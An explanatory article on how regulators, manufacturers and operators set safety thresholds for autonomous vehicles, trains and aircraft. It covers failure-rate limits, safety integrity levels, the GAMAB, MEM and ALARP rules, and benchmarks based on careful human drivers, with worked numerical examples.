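# How operators decide when to trust autonomous systems with safety-critical tasks

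## What a trust threshold is and who sets it

An autonomous system is a machine that works for long periods without human intervention, sensing its surroundings and adjusting what it does. This description comes from Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the record of a 2024 seminar of safety specialists. Self-driving cars, drones, underwater vehicles and service robots all fit it. Some of the tasks these machines do, such as driving a bus, landing an aircraft or picking out a target, are safety-critical, meaning that a mistake can injure or kill someone. Before a machine takes over such a task, somebody has to decide that it is good enough. Its trust threshold is the set of conditions it must meet to be allowed to do the task or keep doing it.

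The operator is the organisation that runs the system and answers for its use, such as a bus company or a robotaxi firm. A supervisor is a person who watches the system, on board or from a remote desk, and can step in. Many laws and manuals call that person an operator too. Approval always comes with limits. A system's operating domain is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may work. A human pilot is supposed to know when the weather is too bad to fly. Without a human, the system itself has to recognise that it has reached its limits and respond safely. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that older safety definitions neglect this requirement.

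The word "autonomous" also has a stricter sense. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes autonomous robots, which make their own decisions, from automated systems, which follow prescribed rules, and it classes driverless underground trains as automated. Rail still belongs with the other cases because its engineers had to decide what it takes to remove a driver long before carmakers did.

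### From hazard to unreasonable risk

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. A bus that doesn't slow down for pedestrians is hazardous, but it harms no one on an empty road. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, say the probability of harm depends on how often the dangerous behaviour arises, how much time the vehicle spends where it could hurt someone, and how likely someone or something is to bring the situation under control. Risk combines that probability with the severity of the harm.

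Suppose a bus's pedestrian detection drops out once in 1,000 hours. That is its failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour, mile or use. If somebody is crossing in front of the bus during one in 100 of those dropouts, and nine times out of ten the pedestrian jumps clear or a backup brake works, there is one collision per million hours. If one collision in ten is fatal, the risk is one death per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. An operator can reduce the risk without changing the failure rate by running the bus where few people cross.

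A vehicle can also be dangerous when none of its components has failed. For example, a working camera can miss a child against a low sun. Carmakers therefore use two standards, which Koopman and Widen compare. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers incomplete specifications and the technical limits of sensors and software.

Some risk always remains after all the safety measures, and this is called residual risk. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that even a vehicle that behaves exactly as specified carries residual risk because it moves in open traffic, and that engineers may call it safe only if this risk is below an acceptable level. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk acceptable, but van Lier and colleagues observe that it doesn't fully settle the principles for making that judgement.

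The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Some risk is therefore tolerable under this definition. In everyday usage, "safe" often means not being at risk at all, which is also how a dictionary will define it. Nolte and colleagues warn that a law written in the everyday sense could leave developers legally exposed whatever they did, or keep the technology off the road.

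### Levels of automation

Two scales describe how much of the work the machine does. For road vehicles, the SAE J3016 scale runs from 0 to 5. At levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering, speed or both while the driver supervises. The driver may disengage only from level 3 upwards, according to the UN rules on driver assistance in EUR-Lex. A level 3 car still needs somebody ready to take over on request. A level 4 car doesn't need this while it is within its operating domain, and a level 5 car could drive wherever a person could. Trains have grades of automation that rely less on staff at each step. The British rail regulator ORR lists them as on-sight (GOA0), non-automated (GOA1), semi-automated (GOA2), driverless (GOA3) and unattended (GOA4). Metros have run at the top grade for more than 30 years, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Future issues and challenges*.

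Neither scale measures danger. Participants in the seminar that Troubitsyna and colleagues organised complained that people had used the SAE levels to influence policy as if risk rose with each level. They thought risk was highest at the middle levels, where the machine does much of the driving but a person still has to catch its mistakes.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is what people believe about a system, and it can be much higher or lower than the system's trustworthiness, which is how well it actually performs.

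Too much trust is the more visible problem. Koopman and Widen describe a US investigation into vehicles with driving automation that hit emergency vehicles in at least 14 crashes, with 15 injuries and one death. Investigators did not find one reproducible defect, but a common theme was that the automation could run outside its operating domain and did too little to make drivers keep watching the road. People relied on it for something it couldn't do. Design can encourage this overreliance, so Van Lier and colleagues would remove features that suggest abilities a robot lacks, such as eyes that cannot see.

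Too little trust also does harm, though it isn't recorded the way a crash is. A supervisor who keeps overriding a reliable system adds human errors to a task the machine would have done correctly. (How supervisors come to trust a machine too much or too little is a separate field of research.) A regulator who insists on zero risk may block a vehicle that would have hurt fewer people than the drivers it replaced. Developers can also make a vehicle too cautious. Nolte and colleagues point out that such a vehicle stops providing mobility, which was the reason for building it.

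A trust threshold should depend on how trustworthy a system is rather than how widely people accept it. People may accept a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative. Van Lier and colleagues conclude that acceptance by a market, or even by a majority, doesn't make a technology's risks ethically acceptable. They also ask who bears the risk and who had the power to agree to it.

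### Four forms of threshold, on one shuttle

A manufacturer that wants to sell a driverless shuttle to carry passengers between a railway station and a hospital in an EU town, for example, needs approval under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation covers fully automated vehicles on predefined routes, among other uses. Four kinds of threshold apply to the shuttle at once.

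A trust threshold can be a **maximum failure rate**. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Strictly, this caps deaths, whatever their cause, and leaves the manufacturer to work out how often each part may fail. Ten shuttles that each run 12 hours a day operate for 43,800 hours a year in total, so at this limit they would cause about one death every 228 years. A fleet of 1,500 would cause one about every 18 months. Manufacturers could register that many vehicles of one type in the EU each year, a cap that the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift, starting with automated valet parking. The suggested death rate is only indicative, and a manufacturer may choose another metric if it can show that this leads to the same absence of unreasonable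 risk.

**A comparison with humans.** The European Commission considers risk unreasonable when it is higher, for occupants and other road users together, than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. On the hospital route, that would be a minibus with a driver. The choice of driver matters a good deal, because a fleet average includes drunk and exhausted people. UN Regulation 157, an earlier set of rules for automated lane keeping, compares the system with a vehicle driven by a competent and careful person. The global rules that UN members adopted in June 2026 also refer to a "competent and careful human driver", and draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves each manufacturer to explain how it determines and applies that concept.

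**A threshold can be a required process or body of evidence.** The shuttle's manufacturer has to document its design and safety reasoning, open its safety management system to an audit, show that its simulations are credible, and report on how the vehicles perform in service. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) treats "safe enough" as an argument as well as a number. Engineers call the written argument and its evidence a safety case. The June 2026 rules make heavy use of this kind of threshold. They require audited safety management throughout the life of the driving system (UN News, 2026), and a session record on GlobalAutoRegs describes the drafts as relying more on management, argument and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The rules should take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving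 cars, says UN* (2026).

A trust threshold can be a rule of conduct that the system may not break. The shuttle must obey local traffic rules. If it cannot avoid endangering someone's life, its software may not weigh people by personal characteristics or put the lives of people outside below those of its passengers. The regulation also sets braking requirements. When a car cuts in at a closing speed of 30 km/h, a shuttle with standing passengers must avoid a crash if the gap is at least 1.9 seconds. With everyone belted in, the figure falls to 0.94 seconds, because the regulation assumes braking at 6 m/s² instead of 2.4. A manufacturer may depart from those parameters if it documents its reasons and shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk, but it has no such option for the ban on weighing lives.

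A single threshold based on the death rate would miss a lot, though it would be simpler. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, for example by blocking crews or driving into emergency scenes. Koopman and Widen note that nobody could definitely tie an injury to any of the interference, so it would barely register in casualty statistics, even though delaying a fire engine puts people at risk. They also cite a recall of driving automation whose makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Breaking traffic law was enough to justify that recall. The average death rate can also improve while the danger shifts from one group of people to another.

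The other forms have weaknesses too. The seminar participants had seen companies treat standards as checklists, and engineers and corporate representatives pursue conflicting aims on the committees that write them. A rule of conduct covers only what its drafters thought of. Troubitsyna and colleagues found no broadly accepted metric for "safe enough" and doubted that numbers alone could settle the question before release. That seems right, and is a good reason to require the shuttle to pass all four.

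### Who can refuse

The developer, here the shuttle's manufacturer, decides first. It defines the operating domain, sets the criteria for acceptable residual risk, and must declare that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. If it can't honestly declare this, it can refuse or shrink the domain until it can, for example by excluding snow. Because the manufacturer also wants to sell shuttles, it isn't the only party that decides.

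An independent assessor comes next. In the EU this is usually a technical service, a testing body that acts for the approval authority. Its staff run tests and spot checks to find out whether the safety argument is sound and whether the manufacturer built what the documents describe, and they can refuse to confirm either.

The regulator, here the type-approval authority, can withhold the certificate. By granting one, it accepts the residual risk for the shuttle's entry into service, but the European Commission leaves the manufacturer responsible for safety over the system's lifetime. National governments may still regulate how driverless vehicles circulate and how local transport services use them.

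In Canada and the United States, manufacturers certify their own compliance with the standards, without prior approval. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* contrasts this with the approach in the EU, Japan and South Korea. A vehicle may therefore reach the American public before any official has assessed it. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can then investigate and require a recall if it finds a breach of the standards or a defect that poses an unreasonable risk.

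The operator can decline to buy the shuttle, or can keep it in the depot on days when its certificate would let it run. The operator's staff work from a manual in which the manufacturer must state the restrictions on speed, lanes and weather, and whether the service needs a supervisor. The operator may set stricter limits than the manual's but not looser ones. An insurer has no role in approval but can refuse cover or charge more for it. Because EU law makes motor liability insurance compulsory, a shuttle that no company will insure cannot legally run, even if it is certified.

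Under the EU rules, a supervisor, on board or remote, can switch the driving system off, order it to stop, or decline to confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes while the shuttle is standing still. These decisions take seconds. The supervisor may not drive the shuttle, which remains the system's task. Once the shuttle has stopped in a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable state that reduces the chance of a crash, it may move off only after its self-checks, the supervisor, or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. The manufacturer must also give passengers a way to request a stop and, in an emergency, to get out once the shuttle is standing still.

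## Choosing a tolerable failure rate

The European Commission's suggested limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour covers the whole hospital shuttle, but an engineer who designs its brakes needs a limit for the brakes alone. The aircraft, process and rail industries worked out how to derive such limits long before robotaxis existed, and people who write rules for autonomous machines now use their numbers.

### One in a billion

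In civil aviation, a failure that would bring down an airliner may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on its rule 25.1309, traces the figure to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that hazards in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly 10% of these, so all the systems of a new aircraft together should cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on Concorde to check this turned out to be impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

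10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever combination of broken parts causes it. The limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. Suppose 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 60,000 hours before they retire, for a total of 60 million hours. A failure condition that just meets the limit has about a 6% chance of occurring in that fleet. If all 100 failure conditions just meet it, the fleet can expect six catastrophic failures. Regulators therefore allow an airliner one such failure per 10 million hours, not one per billion, and that rate excludes the nine accidents in ten that had other causes.

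All the inputs were round numbers, and the count of 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions was an assumption. The FAA has kept the resulting limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It warns that the values are not goals for the accident rate, and that a calculated 10⁻⁹ isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. It also doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable.

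Less severe failures may happen more often:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A little more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew can't be relied on to cope, or a few people are seriously hurt or killed | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

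These classes depend heavily on the pilots. The FAA doesn't think it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error, so a manufacturer may assume in its analysis that the crew will respond correctly to a warning if they can recognise it and respond without excessive workload. It can't assume this for an aircraft that nobody is flying. A failure that is major with pilots on board could be catastrophic without them, which would make its limit 10,000 times stricter.

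EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, planned to apply the same 10⁻⁹ figure to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas, according to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*.

### Safety integrity levels

Outside aviation, the usual scale comes from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems with roots in the process industries. It starts from equipment that is dangerous by itself, such as a chemical reactor, and works out how much its safety functions must reduce the risk. Each function then gets a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, who describe how BMW developed its first level 3 system, reproduce the bands:

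| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The hourly rates apply to functions that run continuously or are needed more than once a year. The right-hand column applies to functions needed less often, such as a valve that relieves pressure in an emergency. Even at the weaker end of SIL 4, a function that runs continuously would fail dangerously about once in 11,000 years.

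A low failure rate is of little use if the function does the wrong thing. A speed limiter that never breaks down will still let a train derail if it has not been given a temporary speed limit. Fowler and Graebner (2023), in *An IEC 61508 Viewpoint on the Safety Assessment of Railway Control Systems*, argue that engineers have concentrated on reliability and neglected what a system does. They would first establish that the system reduces risk enough when everything works, before counting its failures. They also think it naïve to expect that replacing people with more reliable computers will reduce accidents without first checking that the computers can match the people's skills. This objection matters more for autonomous systems than for reactors, because a driver does many things that nobody has written into a specification.

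### How railways decide what is tolerable

IEC 61508 provides the scale, but somebody still has to choose the level. Rail engineers start with a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate at which a given hazard, such as a train running past its stopping point, may arise. CENELEC's *SIST-TP CLC/TR 50451* (2007), a technical report since replaced by a newer standard, makes the railway authority responsible for deriving these rates. What counts as tolerable depends on national or European law, and European countries have developed different rules for it.

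The French rule *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "overall at least as good", compares a new system with the one it replaces. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes it as a requirement to exceed the safety and performance of existing systems, though the name implies that matching them is enough. Because the comparison is overall, one hazard may get worse if others improve enough. GAMAB needs little theory, but it needs a suitable predecessor with a known accident record. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) accepts the human driver as a possible reference for a driverless train, without requiring software to copy each of the driver's mental skills.

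**Minimum endogenous mortality**, or MEM, starts from the risk to an individual. In developed countries, children aged 5 to 15 have the lowest death rate of any age group, and the European rail standard EN 50126 puts it at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year. A new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of this, or 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year. The fraction is small because each person is exposed to many technical systems at once. The corresponding limits are 10⁻⁴ for serious injuries and 10⁻³ for light ones.

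Britain's ALARP rule requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", with no fixed pass mark for the system as a whole. Under the 1949 judgment in Edwards v National Coal Board, an employer must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. To compare the two, the rail industry needs a monetary value for preventing a death. *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* (2017) gives about £1.6 million, which is now an old figure. The guidance also acknowledges that uncertainty about how to weigh cost against risk had made the industry overcautious.

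Under the EU's common procedure for main-line railways, an applicant can justify a significant change by following a code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly (European Commission, 2013). Driverless trains have few codes of practice to follow. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) finds no standards for the functions that would take over a driver's horn and brake, so only the comparison and the estimate remain. For the estimate, the EU has design targets of 10⁻⁷ for an accident with one death and 10⁻⁹ for one with several. Global Railway Review describes these targets as ceilings on the rate of purely technical failures, so they don't limit how often people make mistakes.

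Engineers often put such criteria into a coloured matrix, with probability on one axis and severity on the other. The matrix is less objective than it looks because, as *Is it safe enough?* (2014) points out, its users choose the values on the axes themselves.

### One driverless metro, several answers

An imaginary city wants to remove the drivers from a metro line. The line's trains run for a total of 250,000 hours a year and carry 100,000 regular passengers. With drivers, the line has had one fatal accident every five years, each with one death, or 0.2 deaths a year. The manufacturer predicts 0.15 deaths a year without drivers.

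Under GAMAB, the new system passes. The limit is the old line's 0.2 deaths a year, which comes to 8 × 10⁻⁷ per train-hour.

MEM is much more lenient here. If the passengers share the risk equally, a limit of 10⁻⁵ deaths per passenger per year allows one death a year among 100,000 passengers, five times as many as GAMAB allows. On a line with the same predicted 0.15 deaths a year but only 10,000 regular passengers, MEM would allow just 0.1, so the design would fail under MEM but still pass under GAMAB.

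Even a design that satisfies both may need further safety measures under ALARP. Suppose sensors to detect people on the track would cost £3 million and prevent 0.1 deaths a year for 30 years. The city must buy them, because preventing three deaths is worth £4.8 million at the old British figure of £1.6 million each. Platform doors that cost £60 million and prevent the remaining 0.05 deaths a year would save 1.5 lives over the same period. The city could reasonably refuse to buy them, because £40 million per life is 25 times the official value. A metro can therefore fail ALARP even if it is safer than its predecessor, or pass without a safety measure that would save lives.

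The EU's design targets lead to yet another tolerable rate, because they limit how often each function may fail but set no limit on the total. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a function whose failure could kill several people may fail about once in 4,000 years on this line. The EU wrote the targets for main-line trains, but Fowler and Graebner use the same number for a hypothetical metro with a driver in the cab. They allow a probability of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour that a train overruns its safe route, can't stop before hitting the train ahead, or goes fast enough to derail. They expect each function that prevents these failures to need SIL 4.

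The functions needn't all be equally reliable. According to Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), failures in the modules that drive a train automatically can lead to accidents with several deaths, but these modules don't work alone. On Fowler and Graebner's metro, a separate protection system compares the train's speed with the safe speed and applies the emergency brake if necessary. It can catch many of the driving software's mistakes, so the driving software can be allowed to fail more often than the protection system.

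Drivers used to watch for people on the track, but a protection system of this kind doesn't detect them. An obstacle detector therefore needs its own failure-rate limit. For driverless freight trains, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) chooses SIL 3 because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. That argument doesn't apply to the metro, which carries passengers.

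A real city has to choose its rules before it can calculate anything. Wigger and Haspel (1998) report in *Safety Assessment Of Copenhagen Driverless Automatic Mass Transit System* that the city's driverless metro project used German tramway regulations, together with European rail standards, as the basis for approval. A city that is free to choose its rules can choose the most lenient ones. The safest policy would be to treat GAMAB and MEM as ceilings and apply ALARP below them, because GAMAB alone does not limit the risk to an individual and neither ceiling would require the city to buy the £3 million sensors.

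### From an accident rate to a brake

Carmakers have adopted these rules. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards caused by the limits of sensors and software, lists ALARP, MEM and GAMAB alongside positive risk balance, which requires a system to cause less harm overall than the human activity it replaces. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that each rule needs a benchmark, such as accident statistics, an established system or an assessment of what further measures are feasible.

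The size of the fleet matters for cars, as it did for the shuttles. *What is an acceptable risk?* (2025), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, considers a driver-assistance system that just meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. If 100,000 cars each use it for 1,000 hours, the chance that it kills at least one person is almost 10%. The paper proposes a rate so low that no critical event is likely in the whole fleet during the product's life. This is close to the FAA's definition of an "extremely improbable" failure, one that nobody expects in the lifetime of all aircraft of a type.

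Under this proposal, a manufacturer that sells ten times as many cars must make each one ten times as reliable, although the risk to any one passenger hasn't changed. A manufacturer worried about recalls and lawsuits may well want this. It is harder to justify as a condition for approval, since it could keep a system that saves lives off the road merely because it is popular. Junietz, Steininger and Winner concluded in 2018 that the acceptable risk depends on which group of people bears it and on the share of automated vehicles in traffic, so one number is unlikely to suit every fleet.

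Once a developer has a limit for the vehicle, the next step is to divide it among the hazards. Werling and colleagues work through an example for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They warn that the numbers are illustrative. Human drivers in such traffic cause ten deaths in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. In one hazardous scenario, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car must brake. The developers allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human total. They then make three assumptions:

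- **Exposure:** a car meets such an obstacle once every 50 hours, or 0.02 times per hour.
- **Controllability:** if the system doesn't react, a collision is certain, so the probability is 1.
- **Severity:** one collision in ten is fatal, so the probability is 0.1.

With no braking function at all, the system would cause 0.02 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 deaths per hour, or one every 500 hours. To get down to 10⁻⁹, it may fail to brake in time with a probability of

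10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter

This tolerable failure rate of one in two million encounters covers the whole system, from the sensors to the brake pads. If an engineer allocates a fifth of it to the brakes, the brakes must fail in no more than one encounter in ten million.

The result depends on the accuracy of the assumptions. On a street where delivery vans block the lane every five hours, the same accident target would require a braking function ten times as reliable. If one collision in five were fatal, the permitted failure probability would halve.

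Some hazards are so rare that the car doesn't need a braking function for them. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree would fall into the gap ahead of the car about six times in a billion hours. Even if the system never reacted and one crash in ten caused severe injuries, the risk would be 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which they accept. In another example, an automatic lane change would need a failure rate that the planned sensors can't realistically achieve, so they advise dropping the feature. Limiting the operating domain can also help, but under positive risk balance, the target becomes stricter if people rarely crash in the conditions that remain.

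*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) derives tolerable rates from exposure, controllability and severity in the same way. It adds up the probabilities of separate hazards to get an upper bound on the total, so the hazards' shares together may not exceed the limit for the vehicle. Developers may still move risk from one hazard to another as they learn how the system performs, so an assessor who sees a relaxed limit for one hazard should ask which other limit the developer tightened to compensate.

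### Why software gets a level and no rate

For the same blocked lane, the automotive standard ISO 26262 leads to a different kind of requirement. Its tables sort exposure, controllability and severity into classes and combine them into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. The blocked lane gets ASIL B, the second-lowest level. The calculation above permits only 10⁻⁸ missed brakings per hour, which is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. A developer couldn't tell from the ASIL B rating alone how demanding that limit is. The two scales don't convert into each other, and Werling and colleagues say the calculated number can't simply be turned into an ASIL.

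The ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must work. For hardware, it also limits the failure rate, because parts break at random and databases record how often. Software doesn't wear out. A bug is present from release and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Engineers may not know how often that will be, and according to Werling and colleagues, there is no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability. The FAA adds that testing every state of a complex system may be impossible, so it accepts "development assurance", a planned effort to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code. Its definitions separate such errors from failures, and in practice the 10⁻⁹ calculation covers broken equipment but not bugs.

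Airborne software follows DO-178C, which bases the required development effort on the worst effect a malfunction could have. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, B for a hazardous one, C for a major one, D for a minor one and E for software with no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 26 at Level D and none at Level E. At Level C, tests must run every statement in the code. Level B tests must also exercise every outcome of every decision, and Level A tests must also show that each condition within a decision can independently change the outcome. Meeting a level's objectives does not guarantee a particular number of failures per hour.

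Defenders of this approach can point to aviation, where the FAA considers the in-service safety of aircraft developed under its combined guidance acceptable. Werling and colleagues describe the methods in software standards as tested on past projects. An assessor can also check whether a developer has made the required effort. A developer who had to supply a failure rate for software without an accepted way to measure it would have to guess.

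Critics also have good grounds. Rigorous work shows that a program matches its specification, but Werling and colleagues say many software faults come from a poor or incorrect specification. Fowler and Graebner make much the same point when they complain that functionality is neglected. ISO 26262 also expects developers to fix every error they find, but a neural network that looks for pedestrians will always miss some, however carefully its developers work. The newer automotive guidance on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, recommends the same methods at every integrity level, so it doesn't recommend more rigour where a mistake would do more harm.

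BMW used both methods. Its engineers estimated how often the sensors and their software would miss or misjudge something, and included those rates in the risk calculation. For bugs, they relied on the rigour that the ASIL required. This seems the best compromise available, because it quantifies errors where engineers can count them. However, the calculated residual risk excludes software bugs, on the assumption that careful development has made them rare enough to ignore.

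## Measuring the machine against a human driver

Werling and colleagues started their braking example from how many people human drivers kill in motorway traffic jams. Most thresholds for road vehicles rest on a similar comparison. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that a German government ethics commission called for positive risk balance as a condition for licensing automated vehicles in 2017, and that the German car industry has used it as its main guide to acceptable safety since then. The requirement doesn't specify which human driver the automated vehicle must be safer than.

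### Which human driver

Britain's law commissions consulted the public on three possible safety standards during their four-year review of the law on self-driving vehicles. A vehicle could be required to be safer overall than the average driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault. According to the government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), everyone who replied wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about anything more specific.

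The choice of human benchmark can decide whether a vehicle passes. Suppose drunk drivers cause 30 of every 100 road deaths while driving 1% of the miles. Everyone else causes 70 deaths in 99% of the miles, a rate about 29% below the average. A machine that is 20% safer than the average driver would still be more dangerous than a sober driver, so a passenger who switched to it from a taxi with a sober driver would be worse off.

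The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. A fleet could meet the first aim without meeting the second. If robotaxis caused 20% fewer deaths per mile than the cars they replaced, but were so cheap that people travelled 30% further, deaths would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). The government published draft principles for consultation in June 2026, and it can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the principles.

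Under the draft, vehicles should match careful and competent drivers but need not exceed them. The government argues that this standard is above that of the average driver, that nobody has defined a higher one, and that demanding more than the UN rules would delay vehicles that could prevent crashes. The draft contains ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The government decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions. Trials in Britain are too small to produce enough data soon, crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Casualty figures also arrive too late to help with the decision to authorise a vehicle.

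The "careful and competent" standard still needs a test. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a benchmark driver skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Manufacturers that apply the UN rules of June 2026 may compare their system with a reference driver they construct, or they may list the behaviours of a careful driver and show that the system has them. The draft guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, contains no presumption that either approach is better. Two manufacturers can therefore claim to match the same careful driver while meeting quite different standards.

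### A careful driver in equations

Official statistics give no crash rate for careful drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Engineers instead simulate how a careful driver would respond to particular emergencies. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, the UN's rules for automated lane keeping, covers three: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. If the simulated driver could avoid the crash, it counts as preventable and the automated system must avoid it too. The system doesn't have to avoid the other crashes, although the regulation says automated systems are expected to avoid some of them.

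The regulation offers two models of the driver, and both can only brake. The first consists of fixed delays and limits. When another vehicle cuts in, it works as follows:

1. The modelled driver ignores the other vehicle while its centre stays within 0.375 metres of the middle of its lane, since all vehicles wander a little.
2. Once the vehicle moves further than that, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
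3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow down.
4. The driver brakes only if the two vehicles are less than two seconds from colliding. The braking takes 0.6 seconds to reach its full strength of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a van moving at a steady 40 km/h enters its lane. The gap shrinks by 5.6 metres every second. The modelled driver would lose 6.4 metres of the gap before starting to slow down, and another 3.6 metres while slowing to the van's speed. If the van was at least 10 metres ahead when it began to drift out of its lane, the crash is preventable and the automated car must avoid it. If the van was only 8 metres ahead, the modelled driver would hit it, so the regulation would excuse the automated car. A driver who looked at a phone for one extra second would need almost 16 metres.

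The second model brakes gently, at up to 4 m/s², when a situation begins to look risky, and harder, at up to 6 m/s², when a crash is imminent.

Regulators adopted these models without evidence of how they compare with real drivers in dangerous situations. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, found only one earlier comparison, which used drone footage of ordinary traffic. They tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a US project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each, another car cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time. They reconstructed each incident, mainly from video, removed the volunteer's braking and let each model respond instead.

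The first model generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second braked much earlier than the volunteers, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. The sample is biased in favor of the humans, since every volunteer in it avoided a crash and the researchers left out cases where distraction played a part. But only three of the 685 incidents from which they drew the sample were crashes, so this selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

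A model that brakes too late lowers the standard, because it classifies some crashes as unpreventable even though ordinary volunteers avoided them. The regulation accepts guidance from either model, so a manufacturer can choose the more lenient one.

### Waymo's attentive driver

The US robotaxi company Waymo uses a more demanding model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger when it arises. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain that the model's response times and evasive manoeuvres come from data on real drivers, but that no real driver performs at this level all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. The simulation also gives the model an advantage that no person could have, because it tries braking, swerving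 left and swerving right, and counts whichever turned out best.

In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with NIEON, a model of a sober, attentive human driver. They reported in 2022 that NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes and eliminated 84% of the risk of serious injury. Waymo's own system prevented 75% of the crashes and eliminated 93% of the risk. Attention and sobriety therefore accounted for most of the benefit in these crashes, and the machine added a smaller amount.

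Waymo groups test scenarios by the type of conflict and by who else is involved, and requires its software to do at least as well as the NIEON model in each group before release. This stops good results with cars from hiding bad ones with cyclists. The software may still do worse than NIEON in individual scenarios, which is reasonable because NIEON always picks the best manoeuvre.

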